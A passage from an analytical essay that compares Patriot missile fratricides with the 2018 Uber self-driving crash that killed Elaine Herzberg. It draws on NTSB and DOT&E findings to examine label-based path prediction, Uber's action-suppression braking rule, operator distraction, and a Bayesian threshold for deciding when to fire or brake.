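The Army's first large remedy was Post-Deployment Build 6, a new version of Patriot's software meant to correct many of the problems exposed in Iraq. Along with it, the Army tried out a larger command post for each battalion, the Fire Coordination Center. If the trial succeeded, this centre would take over firing decisions from the battery control stations and battalion command centre. Hawley compared it to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. That comparison gives some reason for doubt, because the crew of the Vincennes repeated one another's mistake in such a room, with many more people present.

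Hawley's team watched a unit prepare for the test of the new software from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. The unit held its scheduled training events, but its crews did not reach the standards those events were meant to produce. During the test, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Some tracks disappeared, the system matched others wrongly, and units lost their network connections.

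Hawley points out that when the crews in a test have had too little training, nobody can tell whether poor results come from the equipment or from the people, so these results do not prove that the new software had failed. But they do show that the whole system, crews included, still had the problem it was supposed to have solved. The Army's evaluators concluded that the Army's training standard did not prepare operators well enough to use the software. According to Hawley, the request to release it still largely ignored the human performance problems. He described enormous pressure to approve the software and fix the problems later.

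Faults in training also persisted for a bureaucratic reason. When a test exposed a hardware or software fault, the programme's managers had to produce a plan to correct it, and an independent evaluator monitored their progress. The evaluator could also inform the commands responsible when a test exposed poor training, but could not require them to respond.

Crews also had little realistic practice. The Pentagon's review of the 2005 tests, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, recommended one or two more simulators that could present a battalion with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. It also recommended testing Patriot in joint exercises with many different types of aircraft. Such conditions would be closer to those in Iraq.

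By 2017 Hawley saw some improvement. The Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, which he considered perhaps the most important change. It had added more oversight of firing decisions, and it used incidents like those of 2003 to teach operators to question the computer's classifications. But it had not made training substantially longer, and its personnel practices still moved people out of the control station before they became truly proficient. Tests of new software still produced incidents like those in Iraq, particularly when events did not go as expected.

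Hawley gives no figures for these later tests, so his assessment doesn't show whether errors became rarer. He was also judging how well the Army had carried out recommendations he had helped to write. But his main complaint was that crews coped with the cases they had rehearsed and struggled with others, as one would expect if the Army had added new examples to a course that still relied on drills.

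### The command network and IFF today

The Army's main answer to the isolation of Patriot batteries is the Integrated Battle Command System, or IBCS. It connects command posts, Patriot radars and launchers, and separate air-surveillance radars in one network. A crew could then see an aircraft through several radars instead of relying on its own battery's track. In principle this addresses the Defense Science Board's complaint that a battery could be "very much alone".

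Whether it does so in practice is not public. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) completed a classified evaluation of IBCS in March 2023. In its report for the 2024 financial year, DOT&E was still asking the Army to complete and demonstrate the corrections it had recommended. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) no longer includes that request but does not say that the Army has made the corrections.

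According to the 2026 report, the Army began another test of IBCS in June 2025 to inform a decision on fielding the system to operational Patriot battalions. The test started late because of problems with the simulations meant to create realistic threats. The Army could not fully fix these problems and had to schedule a retest, which delayed any assessment of effectiveness until at least early 2026. DOT&E planned to classify the results.

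The Army is also developing a new radar for use with Patriot's interceptors. DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)* describes 2024 trials of three prototypes and calls the radar "not currently suitable" because it was unreliable and took too long to set up and pack away. DOT&E could not assess how well the radar works against ballistic missiles, or whether it would survive an attack by anti-radiation missiles, because the simulation was not valid for that test. In 2003, Patriot mistook friendly aircraft for these two kinds of missile.

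Even less is known about IFF. The Defense Science Board was briefed in 2004 on Mode 5, the planned successor to Mode IV. But DOT&E's published assessments of IBCS and the new radar do not report how reliably Patriot now identifies friendly aircraft, or how often either system confuses an aircraft with a missile. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the weaknesses of 2003 remain.

### Did Patriot work "as designed"?

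In the Tornado case, the software applied its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew followed its training. But the criteria were too broad for the weapons Iraq had, and the training taught crews to trust a classification that the Army's own tests had found unreliable. Both were faults in the design of the whole system, not malfunctions. A correct label would very probably have saved the aircraft.

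The F/A-18 case fits the explanation less well. If interference created the missile track, the system failed before it applied any criteria, and its designers can hardly have intended it to report a missile that did not exist. The launch logic did do what the automatic mode required once a launcher was ready, but it was flawed because an officer could start an engagement while believing that he was only preparing for one.

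## Why did Uber's software not predict that a pedestrian would cross its path?

Uber's software kept changing its label for Elaine Herzberg, whereas Patriot's computer kept a wrong label on each friendly jet long enough for a missile to be launched. The changes did as much harm as the labels, because after each one the software stopped using its record of where Herzberg had been. Without that record, it could not work out that she was walking towards the car's lane.

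### What the sensors contributed

The car had one lidar on its roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. The lidar covered all directions to more than 100 metres. The radars alternated between a narrow scan reaching 180 metres and a wider one reaching 65. Uber had also mapped the route in advance, including its kerbs and lane markings, so the software could tell which lane an object was in.

The software combined data from the three kinds of sensor, giving priority to some sensors and favouring recent observations. According to the NTSB, in the last seconds before the crash radar supplied the first label and lidar supplied all the later ones. The forward camera's recording shows Herzberg only from about two seconds before the impact.

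The NTSB did not explain why the lidar data led to these particular labels, noting only that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. Herzberg was pushing the bicycle on her left, so she was between it and the car, and their outlines probably overlapped. Distance may explain the first errors, since she was about 100 metres away when the lidar first detected her. It explains the later ones poorly, because the software labelled her an unknown object again when she was less than 30 metres away.

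### From a label to a predicted path

The software had four labels for the objects it tracked: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other", for unknown objects. The label determined the object's "goal", the movement that Uber's engineers considered typical for that kind of object in that place. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to follow the lane. The software combined this goal with the object's tracking history, the places where it had already detected the object, to generate several possible paths. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the car changed its plan or began its emergency procedure.

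The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes two rules that made this method fail. When the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, even though the sensors had been following the object all along. The software also assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it assumed that the object would stay where it was. It considered such an object a possible obstacle only if the object was already directly in the car's path.

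The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still use a pedestrian's measured velocity to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept detecting them and kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

A single correct label would therefore have done little good. If the software had relabelled Herzberg as a pedestrian 1.5 seconds before the impact, it would have had no goal or tracking history for her, and would presumably have predicted that she would stand still. The label would have had to be correct early and stay correct to change what the car did.

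The NTSB did not report Uber's reasons for the two rules, but both have a plausible purpose. A label may change because the software has confused two objects, for example when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car. The software should not then use the car's history to predict the pedestrian's path. A self-driving car also detects many unknown objects. Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, examined driving data released by Lyft, in which 72 per cent of the tracked objects had the label "unknown". A car that predicted that every unknown object would move into its path could hardly drive. But Uber could have avoided both problems without ignoring sideways movement that the sensors had measured.

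### The predictions, step by step

The table summarizes the NTSB's timeline. Herzberg was crossing from the car's left. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour in the right-hand of two through lanes.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Not considered in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stays still | No history, so no velocity |
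| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | New label, so history unavailable |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | Expected to pass beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying still and following the left lane | No conflict predicted |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | New label, so history unavailable |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | Expected to pass beside the car |
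| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | Car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's lane | Steering plan no longer possible; emergency recognised |

The two wrong predictions alternated because the software needed at least two positions to calculate a direction and speed. After a change of label it had only one, so it predicted that the object would stay still. If the label lasted until the next update, the software had a second position, but it also applied the goal assigned to that label, so it predicted that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would travel up the left lane, parallel to the car. Neither prediction had the object crossing the road.

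The radar estimated Herzberg's speed when it first detected her, but this would have been little help because radar directly measures only how fast something is approaching or receding. She was moving mostly across the beam, so the system had to work out her sideways speed by comparing her positions over time.

The short history available 3.9 seconds before the impact did not correct the prediction either. Herzberg had moved about half a metre sideways at a walking pace since the previous entry in the table, unlike a vehicle following a lane. The software seems to have given the goal more weight than this evidence, though the NTSB did not say how it balanced the two.

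The published rules do not explain every prediction in the NTSB's table. According to the NTSB, the software immediately assigned an object newly labelled as a bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It did so 1.2 seconds before the impact, but at 2.6 seconds it had predicted that the object, also newly labelled as a bicycle, would stay still. The NTSB cautions that the predictions depended on many factors that its table leaves out.

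The assumption that unknown objects stay still was especially harmful 1.5 seconds before the impact. Herzberg was walking from left to right, and the software planned to steer around her on the right, where she was heading. The plan suited a stationary object, but 0.3 seconds later it was no longer possible. The car was already slowing slightly, but only because its route included a right turn at the next intersection.

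Even the software's final prediction got the pedestrian's direction wrong. It detected an emergency because it predicted that a bicycle would travel along the car's lane, and it still had not identified that someone was crossing. It then suppressed braking for one second.

### Predicting the same walk with and without a history

An invented example shows how much the history rule could impair the software's predictions. A person walks across a road at 1.5 metres per second, starting 2 metres from the kerb. A car's lane lies between 9 and 13 metres from the kerb, and the car will reach the person's path in six seconds. The car's software measures the person's position once a second and gives the person a new label every time.

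One version of the software keeps the earlier positions. It divides the distance walked by the time taken, then assumes the person will continue at that speed. In one second, the person moves from 2 to 3.5 metres, a speed of 1.5 metres per second. With five seconds left, the forecast is 3.5 + 1.5 × 5 = 11 metres, in the middle of the car's lane. The other version discards the earlier positions whenever it assigns a new label and predicts the person will stay still.

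| Seconds elapsed | Measured distance from kerb | Forecast for the car's arrival, history kept | Forecast for the car's arrival, history discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 1 | 3.5 m | 11.0 m | 3.5 m |
| 2 | 5.0 m | 11.0 m | 5.0 m |
| 3 | 6.5 m | 11.0 m | 6.5 m |
| 4 | 8.0 m | 11.0 m | 8.0 m |
| 5 | 9.5 m | 11.0 m | 9.5 m |

The version that keeps the history predicts a collision five seconds ahead, while the other predicts it only one second ahead, when the person is already in the lane. Both versions have the same measurements and the same useless labels.

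Real measurements contain errors, which make a longer history more valuable. Suppose each position could be wrong by 20 centimetres either way. After one second, the forecast could fall anywhere between 8.8 and 13.2 metres, slightly beyond the lane on both sides. After two seconds, a forecast based on the first and latest positions would lie between 10 and 12 metres, well inside the lane. If the software had only a tenth of a second of history, the same errors could make its estimate of the person's speed wrong by 4 metres per second, more than twice the true speed. Frequent relabelling would therefore make the forecast unreliable even if the software used all the history it had built up since the last change.

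### Could the software have predicted Herzberg's path without the right label?

Herzberg's real walk seems to have been almost as regular as the invented one. When the radar first detected her, she was about 10 feet (3 metres) from the kerb of the median. Marc Green points out in *Death By Uber 1*, a critique of the official reports, that the police put the impact 8.14 feet into the car's lane. Given the width of the lanes, she walked about 31.5 feet (9.6 metres) in 5.6 seconds, or 1.7 metres per second.

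At that steady speed, she would have reached the left through lane 3.9 seconds before the impact and the car's lane 1.5 seconds before it. This closely matches the NTSB's account, in which she was just entering the left through lane at 3.9 seconds and the software detected an object partly in the car's lane at 1.5 seconds. Green estimates a slightly higher speed, 1.9 metres per second, because he assumes that she started about four feet further back. He calculates that her path was close enough to a straight line at right angles to the road that the difference hardly affects the estimate.

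A rough forecast would have been enough. At 4.2 seconds before the impact, Herzberg was about 5.5 metres from the median kerb, and the car's lane extended from 10.2 to 14.3 metres from it. Any estimate of her sideways speed between 1.1 and 2.1 metres per second would have placed her in that lane when the car arrived. The software could have predicted a collision about four seconds ahead while still labelling her a vehicle, as long as it used her earlier positions and did not let the goal it assumed for a vehicle override them. This calculation assumes that the sensors measured her position reasonably well, but the NTSB published only a few of those measurements.

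Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, found that assuming pedestrians keep their present speed and direction can give better predictions than advanced neural networks. They also concluded that a pedestrian's motion history is irrelevant, but even their simple model needs a current velocity, and software that has only positions needs at least two of them to calculate one. Each time Uber's software changed its label for the pedestrian, it lost the earlier positions it needed for this calculation.

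Pedestrians sometimes stop or turn back, so a car whose software always predicted that they would keep walking would sometimes brake unnecessarily. This is a reason to treat a crossing as one possibility among several. Uber's software already generated several possible paths for each object, but none of its recorded predictions for Herzberg had her crossing the car's path.

### Would a steadier label have been enough?

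Another remedy would be to stop the label from changing so often, for instance by using the most common label from the last few measurements. Ivanovic and colleagues tried this on the Lyft data, in which 2.1 per cent of tracked objects changed label while under observation, usually between "unknown" and a known class. A majority vote over half a second corrected only 1 to 3 per cent of these cases, because most of the wrong labels lasted too long. In one case the software labelled a pedestrian as a car while the person stood beside the test vehicle, waiting to cross.

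The data came from another company's software, so the percentages may not apply to Uber's. Smoothing might have removed some of the rapid label changes between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before the impact. But the most common label would still have been "vehicle" or "other", and neither would have led the software to predict a crossing.

Ivanovic and colleagues proposed a model that does not depend on choosing one label for an object. It keeps the object's past positions, velocities and accelerations, and adds the probability that the object belongs to each class. An object might be rated 50 per cent likely to be a bicycle and 40 per cent likely to be a pedestrian, and a change in those figures would not erase its history. The model also lets every object move in any direction, because rules of motion designed for cars would exclude some of the ways people can walk. The researchers report better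 forecasts when the labels are uncertain. Uber could have kept an object's past positions without such a complex model.

Labels are still useful for prediction. A car cannot move sideways, and a cyclist in a traffic lane will usually follow it. In an example from the same researchers, when a forecasting program misclassified a car as a pedestrian, its predictions of the car's path became much less certain, which could make a self-driving car change its plan abruptly. The label is most useful when an object has just appeared and there is little motion to measure, but Herzberg was in view of the sensors for more than five seconds.

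### Why did the design leave out jaywalkers?

Uber had good reason to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians while the software was driving. Uber also trained its operators with motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians, including jaywalkers. However, its software had no goal to represent jaywalking.

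The road's layout also encouraged people to cross there. The median had a brick pattern that looked like a path, although signs there directed pedestrians to a crosswalk 380 feet to the north. In June 2018 the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in 24 hours along this stretch of road, which had no pavements. A musical event nearby probably raised the count.

The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its software's known limitations, including its inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. The agency accepted that software under development would make mistakes, but faulted Uber for having too few safeguards to deal with them.

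The wrong labels only partly explain why the software did not predict that the pedestrian would cross the car's path. Its rules also made it discard or override the evidence that could have corrected those labels. The software followed its rules, so in that narrow sense the prediction process worked as designed.

### What Uber changed

Uber later revised how the software predicted paths. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and used them together with the object's goal to predict its path. It could also assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was not at a crosswalk.

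When investigators asked what difference the changes would have made, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. Uber told the NTSB that this version correctly classified Herzberg from about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. It would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. According to the NTSB's final report, Uber said this would have prevented the crash.

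Uber produced this result itself, and the NTSB did not describe any independent check of it. Uber's engineers knew about the crash when they prepared the new version, so its success on that one recording is weak evidence of how it would handle other pedestrians. When the company returned to public roads in December 2018, its cars drove only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 miles per hour, well below the speed of the car in Tempe.

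The simulation also provides little evidence about the history rule. The September version included changes beyond path prediction, and it labelled Herzberg correctly, so it did not have to predict the path of a mislabelled person. Uber could have tested that by feeding the old sequence of wrong labels into the new prediction software, but the NTSB reported no such test.

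## Why did neither the brakes nor the operator prevent the collision?

Uber's software detected 1.2 seconds before the impact that the car was about to hit Herzberg, but it did not brake hard. Uber's rules for emergencies required it to first give the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, one second to act, and she was looking down.

### The emergency rule

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or a change in braking, called "jerk", faster than 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). Under the jerk limit, braking took 1.4 seconds to build from zero to 7 m/s².

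An emergency triggered what Uber called action suppression. For one second, the software held back any planned braking while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the car did not alert her that it had begun. If the car could still avoid the collision within the two limits after that second, the software braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, because it was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

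Taken literally, this rule left almost no room for hard braking. An emergency was by definition a collision that the permitted braking could not prevent. One second later, a car travelling at 45 mph would be 20 metres closer and would need to brake even harder, so the permitted braking could be enough only if the object had moved away or the software had overestimated the danger. In a real emergency that persisted, the car would always sound an alert and slow gently.

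Uber told the NTSB that it introduced action suppression because it feared false alarms, in which the software would detect a nonexistent hazard and make the car manoeuvre violently. The fear was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles ran into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times while the software was driving, though the NTSB did not say whether sudden braking caused any of these collisions.

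Comfort may have been another motive. Streetsblog California's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) cites a report in which two anonymous sources at Uber said the company had made its emergency braking less sensitive to unidentified objects. It also quotes a journalist who explained that a more cautious car gives a less comfortable ride. In its account of action suppression, the NTSB mentions only false alarms as a reason.

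The NTSB accepted that briefly delaying a manoeuvre might be reasonable in a system still under development. It objected more strongly to combining that delay with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable.

### The last 1.2 seconds

When action suppression began, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph and, judging by its recorded speeds, was about 22 metres from the point of impact. It was still slowing slightly for its planned right turn. When suppression ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact, it was less than 4 metres away and moving at 40.5 mph. Vasquez had not taken over, and the braking the software was permitted to use could not prevent the collision, so the software sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

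Vasquez disengaged the automated system by turning the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact. The data do not show whether the slowdown had begun by then. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

Some press accounts describe this sequence differently. Fortune (2018), reporting the NTSB's preliminary findings, said the car recognized the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact. Those findings suggested that the car could not brake in an emergency at all while the computer was driving, and Fortune quoted Uber's explanation that it wanted to reduce "erratic behavior". According to the final report, the car could brake in an emergency under certain conditions. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the car alerted the operator as suppression began. The NTSB found that the alert came only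 when suppression ended, too late for her to prevent the crash.

### What could braking have achieved?

The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, travelling at 44.8 mph, or 20 metres per second. If it had started braking then, within both limits, the braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². In that time the car would have covered 25.7 metres and slowed to 15.1 metres per second. It would have needed another 16.3 metres to stop (15.1² ÷ 14), for a total of 42 metres.

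The car could therefore have started braking as late as 2.3 seconds before the impact and still stopped in time. If the software had predicted Herzberg's path correctly before then, the situation would never have counted as an emergency, and action suppression would not have applied.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the outcome depended on how quickly the braking could build up. If the car had immediately braked at 7 m/s², its speed at the point of impact would have been √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3), or about 7.8 m/s (17 mph). The table compares this with other ways of braking from the same moment.

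| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed on reaching the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What the car did | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 5 m/s³ (Uber's limits) | 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 20 m/s³ (the jerk limit Uber adopted later) | 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² immediately | 17 mph |
| 9 m/s² immediately (the car's measured ability) | Stops less than 2 metres short |

Removing action suppression would have achieved little by itself. The software would have concluded at once that it could not avoid the crash, and would have sounded its alert a second earlier. Even if Uber had also let the car brake to reduce the severity of a collision, the jerk limit would have kept the impact close to 35 mph, because the car would have hit Herzberg before its braking reached 7 m/s². At 35 mph the car would have had about four fifths of the kinetic energy it had at 39 mph, compared with about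 a fifth at 17 mph.

These figures assume that the brakes respond instantly, that the car starts from no braking, and that Herzberg is still in its path when it arrives. Real brakes take a moment to respond, which would raise the speeds and could turn the narrow stop in the last row into a slow collision. If the braking instead built on the slight braking for the turn, the 35 mph would fall to about 30. Braking at 7 m/s² immediately would also have delayed the car by nearly half a second, enough time for Herzberg to walk about 0.8 metres further.

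The NTSB found that avoiding the crash at this point required braking harder than Uber's limit of 0.71 times the acceleration of gravity (g). This is consistent with the calculation that a full stop would have required about 0.85 g, which is less than the average of 0.92 g that police had measured for the car's braking ability on that road.

The NTSB's estimate of how long an attentive driver had to react looks cautious. The agency calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of the car entering the straight, which happened 3.9 seconds before the impact. Working from distances gives the driver about 2.6 seconds. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the car's 2.1-second stopping time from the time remaining, but a car braking to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered at a constant speed in the same time.

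### Volvo's own braking system

The Volvo XC90 came with City Safety, a system that warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. It could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize one system's braking commands over the other's if it received both.

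Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done in Tempe. Herzberg's exact movements were uncertain, so its engineers tried 20 combinations of walking speed and crossing angle. In the simulation, the system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. Even if the driver did nothing, the car slowed enough for Herzberg to walk clear in 17 of the 20 runs. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

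Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The result also exceeds the system's limits as stated elsewhere in the NTSB's report. City Safety's pedestrian function worked at speeds up to 43 mph and could slow the car by up to 28 mph. The car was travelling at slightly over 43 mph when braking would have started, and slowing to less than 10 mph would have required a reduction of more than 33 mph. The NTSB did not explain the discrepancy.

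Independent tests give this some support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. In tests by the European New Car Assessment Programme, another Volvo with the same generation of equipment avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph. City Safety would therefore probably have reduced the impact speed considerably, but these tests cannot show whether it would have prevented the crash.

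Uber had a technical reason for switching City Safety off. But its own replacement emergency braking was weaker in some respects, which made the company more dependent on the operator.

### What the operator was supposed to do

Uber's operators had to watch both the road and the automated system, with their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. They also recorded unusual events on a tablet in the centre of the dashboard. The company expected them to take over only if a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misclassified an object.

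An operator could hardly make that distinction from the information available. According to the NTSB, the tablet showed the route and the car's movement while the car was driving. The agency does not mention it showing the labels or predicted paths. An operator who saw a pedestrian ahead would therefore have had to guess whether the software had recognised the danger and was about to brake.

The camera inside the car showed Vasquez looking towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. On her first pass along the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds.

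The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no interaction in the previous 19 minutes. According to Green's *Death By Uber 4*, she said she was messaging Uber's base on Slack as part of her job. Records obtained by the police show that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She had put her personal phone at the bottom of the console, out of the camera's view, and the NTSB concluded that it had distracted her.

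### Would an attentive operator have stopped the car?

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Nothing blocked the view, and investigators found the street lighting much better than the dark video from the car suggests. Four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car at night could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test shows that Herzberg was visible but doesn't show how soon an ordinary driver would have noticed her.

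Green argues that some normal drivers would have hit the pedestrian, and that people supervising an automated car respond more slowly than people driving. The NTSB agreed that people monitor automation poorly, a problem it called automation complacency. This is closely related to the automation bias that Hawley saw in Patriot crews. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt (2019), told the US Senate in *Highly Automated Vehicles* that drivers often disengage while automation is in control. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and each uneventful trip gave her less reason to expect that she would need to act.

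The estimate of two to four seconds therefore describes what an alert driver could have done. Uber needed its operators to stay that alert through hours of uneventful driving but had done little to make this likely.

### One operator, rarely checked

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat at the wheel, while the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the person at the wheel. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had simplified the recording and that the change allowed it to run more cars. *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019) reports that Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, used two people.

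A second operator might have seen Herzberg, and would have made it harder for the first to look at a phone unnoticed. Uber's change from two operators to one also meant that the person responsible for watching the road sometimes had to look away to use the tablet.

Uber banned phone use at the wheel and had cameras that could have revealed violations. But supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. The company kept no record of checks that found nothing wrong. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. The company knew that some operators used their phones, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last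 quarter of 2017.

Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also responsible for safety. Uber replied that it did have safety policies and procedures at the time, though not a formal plan, Beene and Levin reported. The NTSB's findings suggest that having policies was not enough, since the company applied its drug-testing policy only sporadically and did not test Vasquez even after the crash.

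### What the NTSB named as the cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three failings by Uber as contributing factors: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency. It attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture.

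The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's transportation department provided insufficient oversight. The state did not require companies to apply for permission to test automated cars with a person inside. A committee set up to oversee self-driving vehicles had met only twice, IEEE Spectrum reported.

Green found it astonishing that the NTSB described complacency as a predictable result of the operator's task and then named the operator as the probable cause. He suggested that safety agencies tend to give this label to the last person who could have prevented an accident, and to treat the decisions that created the danger as merely contributing factors. By law the NTSB does not assign blame, but readers may easily take "probable cause" to mean the main culprit.

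Green's criticism of the ranking is persuasive. The official statement of cause does not mention the braking rules directly, although the NTSB separately found that they increased the risk. He is less convincing when he suggests that Herzberg's behaviour was probably the major cause, on the grounds that she had the most time to avoid the collision. Her decision to cross does not explain why the car failed to brake when its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision.

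Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a separate statement. He thought Uber's managers had also become complacent, since they removed the second person when testing seemed to be going well.

### Changes to braking and supervision

Uber gradually shortened action suppression and then removed it. It also allowed the car to brake hard to make an unavoidable collision less severe, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. City Safety now stayed on while Uber's software was driving. For this, Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command would take priority.

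Uber told the NTSB that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms. But by then its cars were driving at no more than 25 mph. At that speed they needed only about a third of the stopping distance they needed at 45 mph, so emergency braking would have been necessary in far fewer situations. The tests therefore could not show whether Uber had been right to worry about false alarms at the speed the car was traveling in Tempe.

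Uber also put a second person back in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. The company limited time at the wheel to four hours per shift and set up a separate safety department under an experienced manager. The NTSB said these measures began to address the failings it had found. It recommended that Uber complete the formal safety management system it was planning, which the company expected to have fully in place by 2024.

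### Did Uber's car work "as designed"?

Freethink's *Emergency braking was disabled during self-driving Uber fatality* notes that the NTSB's preliminary report described the self-driving system as "operating normally" when the car hit Herzberg. In a narrow sense, then, the braking logic worked as designed. As Uber had specified, it suppressed braking for one second, calculated that it could not avoid the collision within its limits, and sounded the alert.

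But the specification was unsuitable for a public road. The same rules would have applied 1.2 seconds before the impact even if the software had correctly identified a pedestrian. Uber's design relied on the operator to act in that last second, but the car gave her no warning until 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg.

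## How sure should a system be before it fires or brakes?

Uber's engineers delayed braking because they feared false alarms. The US Army feared misses, where a crew treats a dangerous missile as harmless, so it taught Patriot crews to fire early. Waiting for stronger evidence reduces false alarms but increases misses. Anyone who designs or runs such a system has to choose a balance between the two, and can use elementary probability to do so.

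### The threshold rule

Suppose a system must either act or hold back, and *p* is the probability that the danger is real. Acting on a harmless object causes harm *F*, the cost of a false alarm. Holding back from a real danger causes harm *M*, the cost of a miss. The expected harm of acting is (1 − *p*) × *F*, and the expected harm of holding back is *p* × *M*. Acting is therefore better when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

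Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*) × *M* gives

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *F* / *M*

A system should fire or brake when the odds that the danger is real exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. A probability of 80 per cent, for example, means odds of 4 to 1.

Two disasters in the Persian Gulf provide rough figures. The false alarm on the Vincennes killed 290 people. The miss was on 17 May 1987, a year earlier, when two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark. *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark* (Crane, 2019) gives the toll as 37 sailors dead and 21 wounded. Counting only deaths, *F*/*M* is 290/37, or about 8. By that ratio, a captain deciding whether an aircraft is an attacker or a full airliner should fire only if the odds of an attack are better than about 8 to 1, a probability of about 89 per cent.

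The certainty a captain needs before firing depends heavily on what else the target might be. If the alternative is a harmless military jet with a crew of two, the ratio is 2/37, and firing would be justified at a probability of little more than 5 per cent that the target is hostile.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

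The prior odds are the odds of danger before considering the evidence. They come from base rates, meaning how often dangerous and harmless objects turn up in the same circumstances. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the danger is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the danger is not real. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds by ten, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, however alarming the evidence looks.

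### Patriot: few missiles, many aircraft

Patriot engaged nine missiles in Iraq while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties (flights by a single aircraft). That is about 4,600 sorties per missile, though the Defense Science Board gave the ratio as 4,000 to 1.

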